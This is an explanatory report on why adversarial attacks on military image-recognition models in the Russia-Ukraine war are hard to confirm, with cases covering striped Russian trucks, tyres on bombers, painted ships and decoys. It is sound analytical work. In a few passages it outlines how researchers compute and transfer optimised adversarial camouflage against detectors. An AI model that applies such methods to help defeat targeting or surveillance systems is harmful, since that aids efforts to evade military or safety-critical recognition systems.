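# Why the use of adversarial machine learning in combat is hard to observe or confirm

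## What would have to be shown to confirm an attack in combat?

Adversarial machine learning is the practice and study of trying to make trained models err. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, attributes these attacks to the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. A model that recognises trucks has learned from many examples which arrangements of pixels go with the label "truck", rather than following a written rule for what a truck looks like. A person who can alter the pixels or the examples can therefore alter the answer. Researchers have made image software misread stop signs as speed limit signs this way, and misidentify people who wore particular glasses.

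Militaries have a clear reason to be interested in adversarial attacks. Russia and Ukraine have both been putting image-recognition software on drones since about 2023, and a truck that the software misses may avoid being hit. Yet the public record contains hardly any wartime cases in which anyone has established that such an attack took place and worked. How strongly this suggests that successful attacks are rare depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that somebody would recognise an attack if it happened and that the news would then become public.

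### How a detector reaches a decision

The model at issue is usually a detector, which marks objects in an image and gives each one a class and a confidence score. The detector receives a video frame as a grid of numbers, passes it through many layers of arithmetic, and proposes a large number of boxes. Each box has a score for every class the detector can recognize, such as 0.83 for "truck" and 0.06 for "tank". These scores run from 0 to 1, but they are not reliable probabilities, and a detector can give a high score to a box that contains only a puddle.

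A separate setting, the confidence threshold, is the score below which the system ignores a finding. With the threshold at 0.5, a box that scores 0.51 appears on the operator's screen as a truck, and a box that scores 0.49 doesn't appear. A developer who lowers the threshold gets more false alarms, and one who raises it gets more missed trucks. An attacker therefore only needs to push the truck's score slightly below the threshold to keep it off the screen.

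*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, describes target recognition on a drone as three steps: the software detects an object, classifies it, then tracks it from frame to frame. At 30 frames a second, a truck that stays in view for four seconds appears in 120 frames. An adversarial pattern on the truck has to keep the detector's confidence score low in most or nearly all of them, depending on how the software combines frames.

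Detectors also make ordinary errors, meaning mistakes that nobody caused on purpose. Causes include haze, distance, poor training data and faulty sensors. In CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, said that trees confuse the algorithms and that the software sometimes mistakes a glinting puddle for a vehicle, so his operators double-check automatic locks. Many ordinary errors occur when a scene is out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. NIST places this kind of inaccuracy outside the field of adversarial machine learning, but a missed truck looks the same whether an attack or an ordinary error caused it.

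### Evasion, poisoning and older ways to hide a truck

An evasion attack changes a model's input while the model is in use, so that it misses or mislabels an object. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data or the training process so that the model makes mistakes later, in use. Some attacks need both steps, such as what NIST calls backdoor poisoning. The attacker plants a particular mark in the training images and later puts the same mark in the trained model's input, which causes the model to give the wrong answer.

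CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train models partly on open-source data from social media, so an attacker could conceivably poison the training data. The attacker would still have to get enough bad images, with suitable labels, past the people who prepare the data. Evasion, such as paint on a vehicle, is the form of attack that an outsider has some chance of seeing.

A photograph may not show whether a vehicle's paint is an optimised pattern, meaning one that somebody computed using a model to cause that model or similar ones to make mistakes. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) outlines an early method for vehicles. The attacker trains a second network to imitate how a simulator paints the vehicle and how the detector then scores it, and searches for the camouflage with the lowest predicted score.

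An army will rarely have the enemy's model, so it would have to compute the pattern against a stand-in and hope that the effect carries over. Researchers do test for this. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), researchers developed the pattern using one freely available detector, YOLOv3, then tested it on several others whose inner workings they had not used. They viewed the car in a driving simulator from eight elevations, at two-degree intervals around a full circle, and printed the pattern for 1:24 scale models of an Audi. These tests covered the angles thoroughly, but a model car is very different from a muddy truck a kilometre away. *VFACamou* (2026), which presents a wearable pattern against drone cameras, argues that most earlier studies use only flat images and neglect real conditions such as changing light, and that people easily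 notice many of the patterns.

An improvised pattern is meant to confuse recognition software, but is not known to have been optimised against any model. As far as outsiders can tell, the stripes on some Russian trucks are improvised. Optimised and improvised patterns can both look like random mosaics, so telling them apart requires knowing how the pattern was made.

Ordinary camouflage hides an object from observers in general. Volkov, for example, describes gun crews using netting, branches and logs. A decoy is a false target, such as an inflatable tank, that draws attention away from a real one. Both can cause a model to make mistakes. CSIS lists them among the main problems for target recognition, but elsewhere in the same study says AI can see through them. Both statements can be true, for different models at different times. The Ukrainian defence ministry's test images include tanks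 in bushes and under anti-drone nets, and developers retrain their models as disguises change.

Whether a camouflage net counts as adversarial machine learning depends on why the crew hung it. A crew that hung it to hide a gun from human pilots has not attacked a model, even if a model then missed the gun. Most crews presumably want to hide from everything, and the definition does not clearly include or exclude those cases.

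### Where fielded systems use machine learning

An adversarial attack is possible only if the target runs a machine learning model, and most drones in the war in Ukraine have flown without one. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about one for every 200 of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) concluded that neither side had used such drones at scale by early June of that year.

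The use of semi-autonomous drones in combat has grown. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* reports that one Ukrainian model, the Bumblebee, had made more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, according to its makers' documents, and that its pilots later put the figure several times higher. But the same article adds that drones flown entirely by people were still the large majority and caused most of the casualties. If a painted truck survived a drone in 2024, the drone was probably flown by a person over a video link and had no detector.

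Where models are at work, they do different jobs, and paint matters to some of them and not to others.

Optimised patterns are designed to stop software from detecting targets from the air. The Ukrainian company ZIR sells a module that it says detects infantry, cars, trucks and tanks and locks on from 1 km away. CSIS gives 1 km as the average recognition range in combat. But a Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that the cameras on small first-person-view drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. CSIS drew heavily on officials and manufacturers, so the lower figure deserves some weight. It also means that the camera alone can explain many misses at long range.

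Keeping a lock on a target in the last stretch of flight is a different task. A pilot using the guidance module from The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, finds a truck on the screen and flips a switch. A red square closes around the truck, one algorithm follows it, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the target's outline. Other products are simpler, and such guidance ranges from a pre-programmed routine to a more advanced system with AI, according to УНІАН's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a Ukrainian agency's summary of reporting by Business Insider.

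A lock that only compares each new frame with a stored picture of the target may contain no trained detector. Paint that lowers a detector's "truck" score may not affect such a lock, and a bold pattern could even make the target easier to track. Locks do sometimes slip, as when a Russian Lancet-3 drone veered away from an armoured vehicle at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, but a slipped lock is a tracking failure and provides little evidence about a detector.

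Drones also navigate by landmarks. Ukrainian long-range drones compare sensor readings with satellite and terrain data loaded before launch, along routes that usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reports a trial of AI navigation on a ground robot during a combat mission. An attacker would have to change the landmarks to mislead these systems, since painting a truck would not affect how they navigate.

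Sorting imagery is the least visible use of machine learning in combat. The Avengers team in Ukraine's defence ministry builds models for drone footage. These help rank live video on the VEZHA streaming system, so that analysts look first at the feeds where something is happening. Russia has used machine vision since 2023 to find weapons in reconnaissance data and list their coordinates, leaving the decision to people, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. A successful attack on such a system would, for example, leave a truck off a list, without making a drone swerve or causing anything odd to appear on camera.

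### Where a person still chooses the target

In most of these systems, a person picks the target. CSIS found in its interviews that people still decided whether to strike. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, later told Business Insider that every system in the field largely keeps a person in the loop.

Some reports describe exceptions. The Institute for the Study of War noted in 2025 that the Russian V2U drone reportedly detects, classifies and selects targets without needing an operator to approve the strike. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*, the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov explains that an operator can tell such a drone to fly a certain way and attack the first warehouse that matches a given picture. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly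 Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test near Chasiv Yar. The test supposedly took place around the middle of 2024, and the public heard of it two years later.

Even for one well-known drone, the American-made Hornet that Ukraine flies, published accounts disagree on whether a person or software chooses the target. Zhluktenko describes a target lock that finishes the attack if the satellite link drops. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, reports that experts told the BBC the Hornet finds and tracks targets itself once it has been sent towards an area. A Russian drone designer, Dmitry Kuzyakin, claimed in July 2026 that the Hornet's makers had left the choice of target entirely to program code, according to Фещук (2026), in *Эксперт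 объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*. By October, he was instead saying that the drone runs preset navigation and recognition algorithms, not "smart AI", according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026).

Kuzyakin is not a neutral witness, and in July he claimed that the Hornet was endangering civilian buses. The accounts may also describe different versions or modes of the drone, and a "preset" recognition algorithm can still be a trained detector. But anyone who wants to show that paint fooled a Hornet has to know which description fit that drone at the time.

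An operator watching the drone's video can spot a truck that the detector missed, or decline to attack one that it found. The drone's actions are therefore poor evidence of the detector's output.

### The four facts

A confirmed case of an attack in combat needs four facts, and each calls for its own evidence.

1. **A measure aimed at a model.** Somebody painted the truck, or planted the training images, in order to make a model err. Orders, instructions, the file behind the pattern or the word of the people involved could show it.
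2. **A model in use that met it.** Recognition software was running and the pattern came into the camera's view (or, with poisoning, the model in use had learned from the bad data). It is not enough that drones of that type sometimes carry such software.
3. **An error by that model.** A record shows that the truck was in the frame and that the model gave it the wrong class or a score below the threshold.
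4. **Proof that the measure caused the error.** Without the pattern, the same model would have found the truck in the same conditions. The direct way to find out is a replay test: run the same model again on the recorded images with the suspected pattern removed, and see whether the error disappears.

The first three conditions can all hold while the last fails. A crew may paint its truck to fool detectors, and a detector may pass over the truck and miss it because of haze rather than the paint. An advertisement painted on a commandeered truck could also cause a detector to make an error, but this would be an ordinary error rather than an attack because nobody intended it.

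In a laboratory, one team has all of this information because it makes the pattern, chooses the model, reads the scores and then removes the pattern. In a war, the information is spread among different groups, as a hypothetical case illustrates.

### A drone passes a painted truck

Suppose a supply truck with black and white blocks on its cab and canvas drives along a road 25 km behind the front. An enemy strike drone with an onboard detector comes down the same road, passes over the truck and flies on. Four parties might later try to say what happened, including an open-source analyst abroad, who works from public material such as posted video, photographs and commercial satellite images.

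| Who | What they know | Was the paint aimed at a model? | Did a model in use meet it? | Did the model err? | Did the paint cause the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck crew | Who ordered the paint and why; that a drone flew over | Yes | No | No | No |
| Drone operator | Whether recognition was on; what the screen showed; their own reasons for flying on | Can only guess | Yes | In part, if the video showed a truck with no box around it | No |
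| Software developer | The model version and threshold; every frame and score, if the recording came back | Can only guess | Yes, with the recording | Yes, with the recording | Perhaps, by a replay test |
| Distant analyst | A posted clip of the truck; perhaps a satellite image of the road | Can suspect it | No | No | No |

The truck's crew has the least evidence about why the drone didn't attack, though they are likely to credit the paint. They can't tell whether the drone used image-recognition software or only a camera and a pilot, or whether it was on its way to a fuel depot. The drone's operator knows these things, and may remember seeing the truck clearly and mistaking it for a wreck.

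Only the developer can investigate the cause. Suppose the truck scored 0.38 against a threshold of 0.5. If the same frames score 0.71 after the developer edits the blocks out, the paint very probably caused the low score. If they score 0.41, something else did. Even a score of 0.71 would not show that the blocks were painted to evade detection, since they might be a unit's marking. The truck's crew could explain what the blocks were for, but they are on the other side of the front.

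An army can gain some of this knowledge by capturing enemy equipment. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage of a Russian drone. If the truck crew's army recovered the enemy's software unencrypted, it could run the model on pictures of its own painted trucks and learn whether the pattern tends to work. To learn whether the pattern worked on the road that day, it would also need the frames the drone recorded as it passed.

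## What has been reported from recent wars?

At the end of May 2026, photographs began to circulate of Russian military trucks much like the one in that example, painted with bold black and white stripes. Russian bloggers explained the paint as a way to confuse AI-guided drones. In 2023, Russia laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers. A US official later mentioned tyres on wings in a talk about AI, and some news outlets have treated her remark as confirmation that the tactic was aimed at software, or even that it worked. In both cases, people have published many opinions about the purpose but almost no evidence of an effect.

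### Striped trucks on the supply roads

The pictures appeared on social media channels on both sides. Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) reproduced a 29 May post on X in which an account called Drone Wars showed a striped KAMAZ, a heavy Russian truck, and credited Ukrainian channels. УНІАН named one such channel, Exilenova+. On 31 May a Russian military blogger shared a photograph of a striped KAMAZ on Telegram and described the paint as an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a republished France 24 report, adds that a Russian blogger identified the drone as the Hornet. These explanations come from bloggers, not from the crews or whoever ordered the paint.

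*Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, an article on the American military news site The War Zone, identifies at least two designs in the images. A KAMAZ had broadly straight stripes, while a Ural, another heavy truck, had a swirling, leaf-like pattern. Both patterns extended to the wheels and tyres. The site could not tell whether the painters had put white over black or over the trucks' usual dark green.

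The timing fits the bloggers' explanation. Ukraine had been increasing drone strikes on supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front, according to RFE/RL. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) cites a count by the open-source project Oko Gora of more than 60 trucks burned on two highways in three weeks of May. Some of the drones on these missions probably carried recognition software. *Ukraine's "Hornet" Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own*, by Khomenko, describes footage posted on 13 April of a Hornet-type drone with an automated targeting system striking Russian trucks.

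The design of the paint also suggests that it was meant to confuse software. Bold stripes make a truck easier for a person to notice, so they are of little use as ordinary camouflage. James Patton Rogers, who studies drone warfare at Cornell University, told France 24 that the aim was "almost certainly" to complicate drone targeting.

This is reasonable but circumstantial evidence for the first of the four facts, that somebody aimed the measure at a model. The stripes could complicate drone targeting by confusing a human pilot about which way a truck is facing. Conspicuous paint can also help friendly forces recognise a vehicle. Nobody quoted on the trucks claims that a model was used to compute the stripes.

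The second fact is harder to establish. RFE/RL mentions that AI may flag objects for a Hornet's operator, so a detector may have been running on some flights over these roads, though not necessarily on one that encountered a striped truck. Charter 97 relays a related objection from the Russian blogger Kirill Fedorov, who said this kind of camouflage is useless if a person is flying the drone.

Russian forces may have had a chance to learn more than they have published. Lenta.ru mentions a photograph from May of a Hornet stuck in the roof of a Russian van. If its software was readable, engineers could have tested patterns on it. The bloggers' comments give no sign that anyone did, and several bloggers said they were unsure whether the paint would work.

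### Would a detector miss a striped truck?

The argument that striped paint would confuse detectors rests on how they learn. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles out of distribution, meaning that they look different from those in the detector's training data. Models learn features such as colours, patterns and textures, according to Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy. In Ukraine, forest-green paint and the "Z" that Russian forces put on their vehicles would be obvious features to learn. Stripes hide some of these and add others that were absent from the trucks in the training data.

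De Cubber also gave a reason why a military detector might be easier to fool than a civilian one. Its developers want it to recognize only a narrow range of vehicles, so that a model trained on military buses does not start marking school buses. Accepting only close matches to known military vehicles makes a model safer for civilians, but it may also make the model more likely to reject a military truck in unusual paint.

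None of this shows how large the effect is. De Cubber said that dazzle patterns would "certainly" affect a detector's performance if they were missing from the drone's database, but the truck's score could fall and still stay above the confidence threshold. Neither he nor Humphreys claimed to have tested the Hornet's model. A detector trained on trucks in many colours, or on trucks partly hidden under nets and branches, might rely more on shape and still detect striped trucks well.

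Some later summaries dropped this caution. RFE/RL wrote that the patterns "may be able" to throw some systems off. In June, Humphreys's own laboratory summarised the article under a stronger headline, UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), and wrote that experts "confirm" the patterns can do this. A reader who saw only that headline could easily think that somebody had watched a drone fail. A month later, in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), Humphreys again said only that an AI seeing a striped truck "may not realize" what it is looking at.

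Several Russian bloggers doubted the paint would work. The Telegram channel Military Informant said it was meant to stop AI drones from identifying targets but was unlikely to affect the algorithms in current attack drones, though it would have to be tried in practice to know. Another channel, Two Majors, joked that the stripes would help only if the KAMAZ was driving in a herd of zebras. It reported showing the truck to three AI chatbots, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, which easily recognised both the truck and the camouflage.

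The chatbot experiment did test the pattern on some models, but not on the kind that runs on a drone. A drone's model has to fit on a small onboard computer and handle moving video taken from a distance, whereas a chatbot runs on large computers in a data centre and, in this test, presumably received a clear photograph. In KJZZ's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, also described his drones' software as very different from data-centre AI. Two Majors argued that even the Hornet's "more primitive" machine vision would recognise the truck, but Charter 97's account reports no test of that claim.

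The Ukrainian defence outlet Defense Express was sceptical for another reason. Navies developed dazzle paint in the First World War to make it harder for people to judge a ship's course and speed. Khomenko, in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, summarises the outlet's point that recognition software does not work from those measurements. That is a good reason not to treat dazzle-painted ships as evidence that the paint works on trucks. But it does not rebut Humphreys's argument, which depends on what was in the training images and would apply equally to a truck painted with flowers.

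The strongest practical objection is that drones may use thermal cameras, which form a picture from the heat that objects give off, so a warm engine can stand out whatever colour the bonnet is. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and that the stripes would offer very little protection if detection relied mainly on the thermal one. Nick Reynolds, a land warfare specialist at the British defence institute RUSI, said the result would depend on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, on how the drone combines the two kinds of image, and on whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature or is used with thermal camouflage. Sunlight heats black paint more than white, so the stripes might still be partly visible in a thermal picture, but a pattern designed for an ordinary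 camera could look quite different there.

Any effect would also depend on the date. Humphreys expected a particular paint pattern to stay useful only briefly, because developers could retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern again. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought Ukraine could update its algorithms once it had encountered enough of these trucks. The War Zone pointed out that a drone could be trained to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warned that a model trained too heavily on one pattern might start flagging a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. A striped truck that a drone missed in early June might therefore have been easy to find in August, so a successful strike in August would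 not show that the paint had been useless in June.

### What happened to the trucks after May

In the following months, there were more statements than results. A Ukrainian officer named Kolesnyk said in an interview reported by UNITED24 Media (2026) that the paint would "not prevent us in any way" from burning the trucks. He has an obvious reason to say so, and he could be right even if the paint fools a detector, because an operator can still steer the drone by hand.

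RFE/RL noted that the swirling pattern might be a sign that the Russians were already changing their designs. They may have learned that the straight stripes did not work, but the trucks could just as well have been painted by different people in different units. The two designs appeared on different makes of truck within days of each other, which left little time to test the first and learn from it. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, said that Ukraine was adapting too but declined to give specifics.

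Later in June, Russian forces were using more civilian-looking vehicles to carry supplies, according to the monitoring project Krymskyi Veter, whose findings UNITED24 Media reported. This is weak evidence that the striped paint failed. Russian forces would have had less reason to disguise trucks in another way if the stripes had worked well, but the change coincided with restrictions on freight traffic towards Crimea, and a civilian disguise, unlike stripes, may also deceive a human operator.

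KJZZ reports that by late October, dozens of Ukrainian units were using the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone from The Fourth Law whose onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres of flight. Recognition software therefore probably had more opportunities to encounter striped trucks. But none of the bloggers, officials and experts quoted here describes an encounter in which a particular drone, with its recognition software running, hit or missed a particular striped truck. The third and fourth facts cannot be examined without at least one such account, which a drone operator might be able to give in an interview.

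### The tyres on Russian bombers

Russia has put tyres on parked aircraft, which may have been meant to confuse missile seekers that match images. A satellite image of 28 August 2023 shows tyres on the wings and central fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2, a Russian air base some 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. Ukrainian long-range drones had attacked the base many times. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) describes later photographs of tyres on other types of aircraft, including Tu-160 bombers and a Su-34 strike jet.

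Some observers thought the tyres might give the aircraft a little physical protection. The War Zone argued that they were more likely there to confuse image-matching seekers, which compare the view from a camera in the missile's nose with target images loaded before launch. Ukraine already had Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG missiles, which use infrared imaging in the last stage of flight. At around the same time, it began using a land-attack version of its own Neptune missile, which reportedly also has an infrared imaging seeker. Tyres could affect an infrared image more than paint would, because they cover the metal with objects that warm and cool differently.

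Even if The War Zone is right about the purpose of the tyres, they may not be an example of adversarial machine learning. A seeker can compare images without a trained model, as the simpler target locks on drones do. The tyres would count if Russia meant them to fool trained recognition software on drones or missiles, or software that searches satellite images for aircraft.

Most of the confidence about their purpose comes from remarks by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. She made them on 13 September 2024 at a public event in Washington, and the transcript is available as CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). She was discussing Desert Sentry, an experiment in letting military staff retrain image-recognition models themselves, without an engineering team. She explained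 that a model updated twice a year is of little use against an enemy who changes vehicles or starts covering things with tarpaulins.

To illustrate this, Moore gave what she called a "classic unclassified example". She said that when a plane seen from above has tyres on its wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She added that if retraining takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Moore was discussing how analysts sift large amounts of imagery. In that passage she did not mention Russia, an air base or a missile, or describe any particular model's failure.

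Moore almost certainly had the Russian bombers in mind. The host, Gregory Allen, had just been talking about how quickly Russian tactics change in Ukraine. In an earlier joint interview, DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants 'self-service' computer vision for warfighters*, her colleague Michael Foster, who was CENTCOM's chief data officer, had described a picture "in the media" of tyres on a Russian strategic bomber, and Moore agreed that it was the best example of their problem. But Foster said that the Russians were "presumably" trying to defeat whatever was targeting the bombers. He was interpreting a published photograph, as journalists had done.

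Reports of Moore's talk then went further than she had:

- The War Zone's headline on the day of the event announced that the US military "confirms" the purpose of the tyres. The article quotes her remark about a user who notices that an adversary has changed something visually, and adds "with the tires" in square brackets. The addition is understandable, since she mentions wings later in the same sentence, but it ties a general remark about retraining to one Russian measure.
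- The Defense Post reported that, according to Moore, the tactic "likely" aims to confuse image-matching weapons. That is more cautious about certainty, yet it still attributes to her a statement about weapons.
- Libertad Digital, writing about the striped trucks in 2026, stated that senior CENTCOM officials had confirmed that the tyres succeeded in confusing the computer vision of Ukrainian cruise missiles. Moore's remarks contain no such claim.

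Moore's words are some evidence that tyres could make an image-recognition model miss an aircraft, but they do not show that tyres placed for this purpose misled any weapon. CENTCOM may well have tried this on its own models, though she did not describe a test. The result of such a test would be more like a laboratory finding than a case from combat.

Moore's statement is not strong evidence about Russian intentions either. As a senior CENTCOM official, she might have access to intelligence on the subject, but she chose the example because it was unclassified, and she cited no Russian order or source. The War Zone's explanation is still plausible because it fits the weapons Ukraine was acquiring at the time.

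### Painted ships, false aircraft and dazzle drones

In 2023 Russia also repainted some surface ships of its Black Sea Fleet in a way that broke up their outlines. The War Zone interpreted this, too, as an attempt to confuse imaging seekers. As with the tyres, this raises the question of whether the seekers use trained models or fixed rules.

In a more elaborate example, an observer, Massimo Frantarelli, posted photographs on 13 September 2026 of two small anti-submarine ships near St Petersburg with a row of buildings painted along their hulls. Their gun turrets had tiger-like stripes, and other ships in the Baltic fleet had black and white bands, according to Centrum.cz's *Ruská Baltská flotila maskuje lodě jako „domy s okny"* (2026). The Czech article describes protection against drones as the clear motive, but notes that nobody has verified the effect in combat. Painted buildings can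 also mislead a person looking at a harbour from a distance. Germany disguised the battleship *Tirpitz* as buildings in the late 1930s, according to the same article, long before recognition software existed. The turret stripes are better evidence of an attempt to fool a model than the painted windows are, but neither is conclusive.

At Engels-2, satellite images show outlines of Tu-95 bombers painted on the tarmac next to real ones. A submarine outline with a false conning tower has appeared at a Russian naval base. To fool software, these decoys would have to make it detect a target where there is none, which is the opposite of the error that striped trucks are meant to cause. A flat outline might fool a model that searches satellite images, a missile seeker, or a tired analyst looking at a blurred photograph. A missile strike on an outline would leave visible damage, whereas a drone passing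 over a truck would leave none. But a missile flying to fixed coordinates could hit the same patch of concrete without recognising anything.

A July 2026 article from *The Economist*, which Infobae published in Spanish, reports that some Russian drones now have dazzle paint. The article says the paint is "presumably" meant to make the drones harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify. It does not name a unit or an interceptor that had trouble identifying one, so even the purpose is an inference from the drones' appearance.

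The latest measure is meant for the same roads as the striped trucks. In November 2026, monitoring channels published photographs of pickup trucks carrying uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns, and reported mannequins in small roadside dugouts. These decoys imitate the mobile teams that Russia uses to shoot down drones. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) says the mannequins are probably meant for drones that can identify targets themselves, and that there is no reliable data on whether they work. A mannequin that fools a detector would often also fool a pilot watching a poor video link, so the mannequins are weaker evidence than the stripes of an attempt to deceive a machine.

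### Other wars and less visible attacks

All of these cases come from Russia's war with Ukraine, where soldiers, bloggers and monitoring channels post large numbers of photographs. Armies also use recognition software elsewhere. Imaging and Machine Vision Europe's *US Department of War uses AI vision in Operation Epic Fury* reports that the United States used computer vision from Project Maven, its AI programme for analysing military imagery, in the 2026 conflict in the Middle East. A model was certainly in use there, but that does not show whether Iranian forces tried to fool it, and the lack of a famous photograph from Iran is poor evidence that they did not.

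If these measures were attacks on models, they were all evasion attacks rather than poisoning, though a collection of cases built from social media would miss poisoning even if it were common. None of the measures is known to involve an optimised pattern, and the simpler explanation for the stripes is that somebody painted them by hand, copying an old idea.

### The cases against the four facts

In the table, "not shown" means that the published accounts above offer no evidence for the fact. Somebody may still hold that evidence privately.

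| Case | Was it aimed at a model? | Did a model in use meet it? | Did the model err? | Did the measure cause the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped and swirled trucks, 2026 | Probably, judging by the bloggers' comments, the timing and the conspicuous paint | Plausible, as drones with recognition software attack trucks on these roads; no specific encounter shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Tyres on bombers, from 2023 | Possibly; the intended target may have been a seeker with no trained model | Not shown | Not shown; Moore spoke of computer-vision models in general | Not shown |
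| Black Sea Fleet hulls, 2023 | Possibly; the same doubt about seekers applies | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Baltic Fleet house fronts and stripes, 2026 | Possibly; the house fronts could also be meant for people | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Aircraft and submarine outlines | Possibly; they could also be meant for people or simple seekers | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Dazzle paint on Russian drones, 2026 | Presumed from the paint | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
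| Roadside mannequins, 2026 | Possibly; they could also distract human pilots | Plausible, on the same roads as the trucks; no specific encounter shown | Not shown | Not shown |

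## Can a single failure be traced to an attack?

Suppose a drone operator reported that the recognition software was running when a striped truck crossed the picture, and that no box appeared around it. The report would be evidence that the software missed the truck, but not that the paint caused the miss, since haze, a dirty lens or a high detection threshold can also keep a box off the screen. Detectors also miss plain trucks often enough that an ordinary cause may be more likely, even if the paint can fool them.

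### From the lens to the decision

Mud or condensation on the lens, poor focus and the drone's vibration can blur the truck's edges. The camera's sensor records only a limited range of brightness, so when the exposure is set for a bright sky, a truck under trees may look almost black. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one set of tests for self-driving cars with 27 kinds of natural fault, including bad weather, sensor noise and misaligned sensors.

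Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, measured the effect of such faults on a standard image classifier, a model that gives one label to a whole picture. Its accuracy averaged 60% in artificial fog, 45% with altered contrast and 40% when the picture was out of focus. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found that four newer detectors, including three generations of the widely used YOLO family, also lost accuracy steadily as image quality fell. Better training can limit the loss. *COD10K-C* (2026) tested models that detect camouflaged objects on images with eight kinds of fault, and presented one that kept 92.3% of its normal performance.

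Fixing one fault can worsen another. When Ford and colleagues added random noise to the training pictures, accuracy on noisy test pictures rose from 40% to 68%, but accuracy on foggy ones fell from 60% to 54%. A drone unit that installs a software update could therefore start missing trucks in fog that the previous version would have found.

Compression is a less obvious cause of failure. Cameras and recorders discard fine detail to make video small enough to store or send. One of Ford and colleagues' models labelled a noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence, then labelled a compressed copy "submarine" with 52%. A person would struggle to tell the two pictures apart. Across the noisiest test pictures, compression cut that model's accuracy from 57% to 10%.

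Interference on a drone's radio link degrades the operator's picture. It also degrades the detector's input if the detector runs on the ground and analyses streamed video, but not if it runs on the drone. Jamming is also a common reason for drones to miss altogether. Euromaidan Press's *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* (2025) cites an estimate that jamming stops at least half of first-person-view drones before they reach the target.

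A drone with automatic guidance can keep flying after it loses its link to the operator, but the operator may then be unable to see what happens. The AI Incident Database includes an account of a 2025 strike in which a Bumblebee drone lost contact with its operators while diving at a building and steered itself into an outside wall. A second drone filmed the impact. If the Bumblebee had hit a nearby shed, the film would have shown the mistake but not the steering commands that led to it.

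The detector can miss a truck in a good picture because its training data contained nothing similar. Adversarial patterns act at this same step and usually have the same result, a missed object. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested models against adversarial patches, optimised patterns that cover part of a scene. Three conventional detectors failed mostly by not reporting the object at all, even on street scenes unlike those used to develop the patches.

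Some models that combine images and language behaved differently on the new scenes. One model's omission rate fell from 56.7% to 4.6%, and most of its remaining errors were boxes drawn in the wrong place or around the wrong object. An attack on such a model could look like an ordinary mistaken strike rather than a missed detection.

The tracker then links detections from successive frames. If it requires a box in four of the last five frames, for example, a truck that keeps disappearing behind branches may never be tracked. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 also discards any correct detection that scores 0.55, whether or not the truck is painted.

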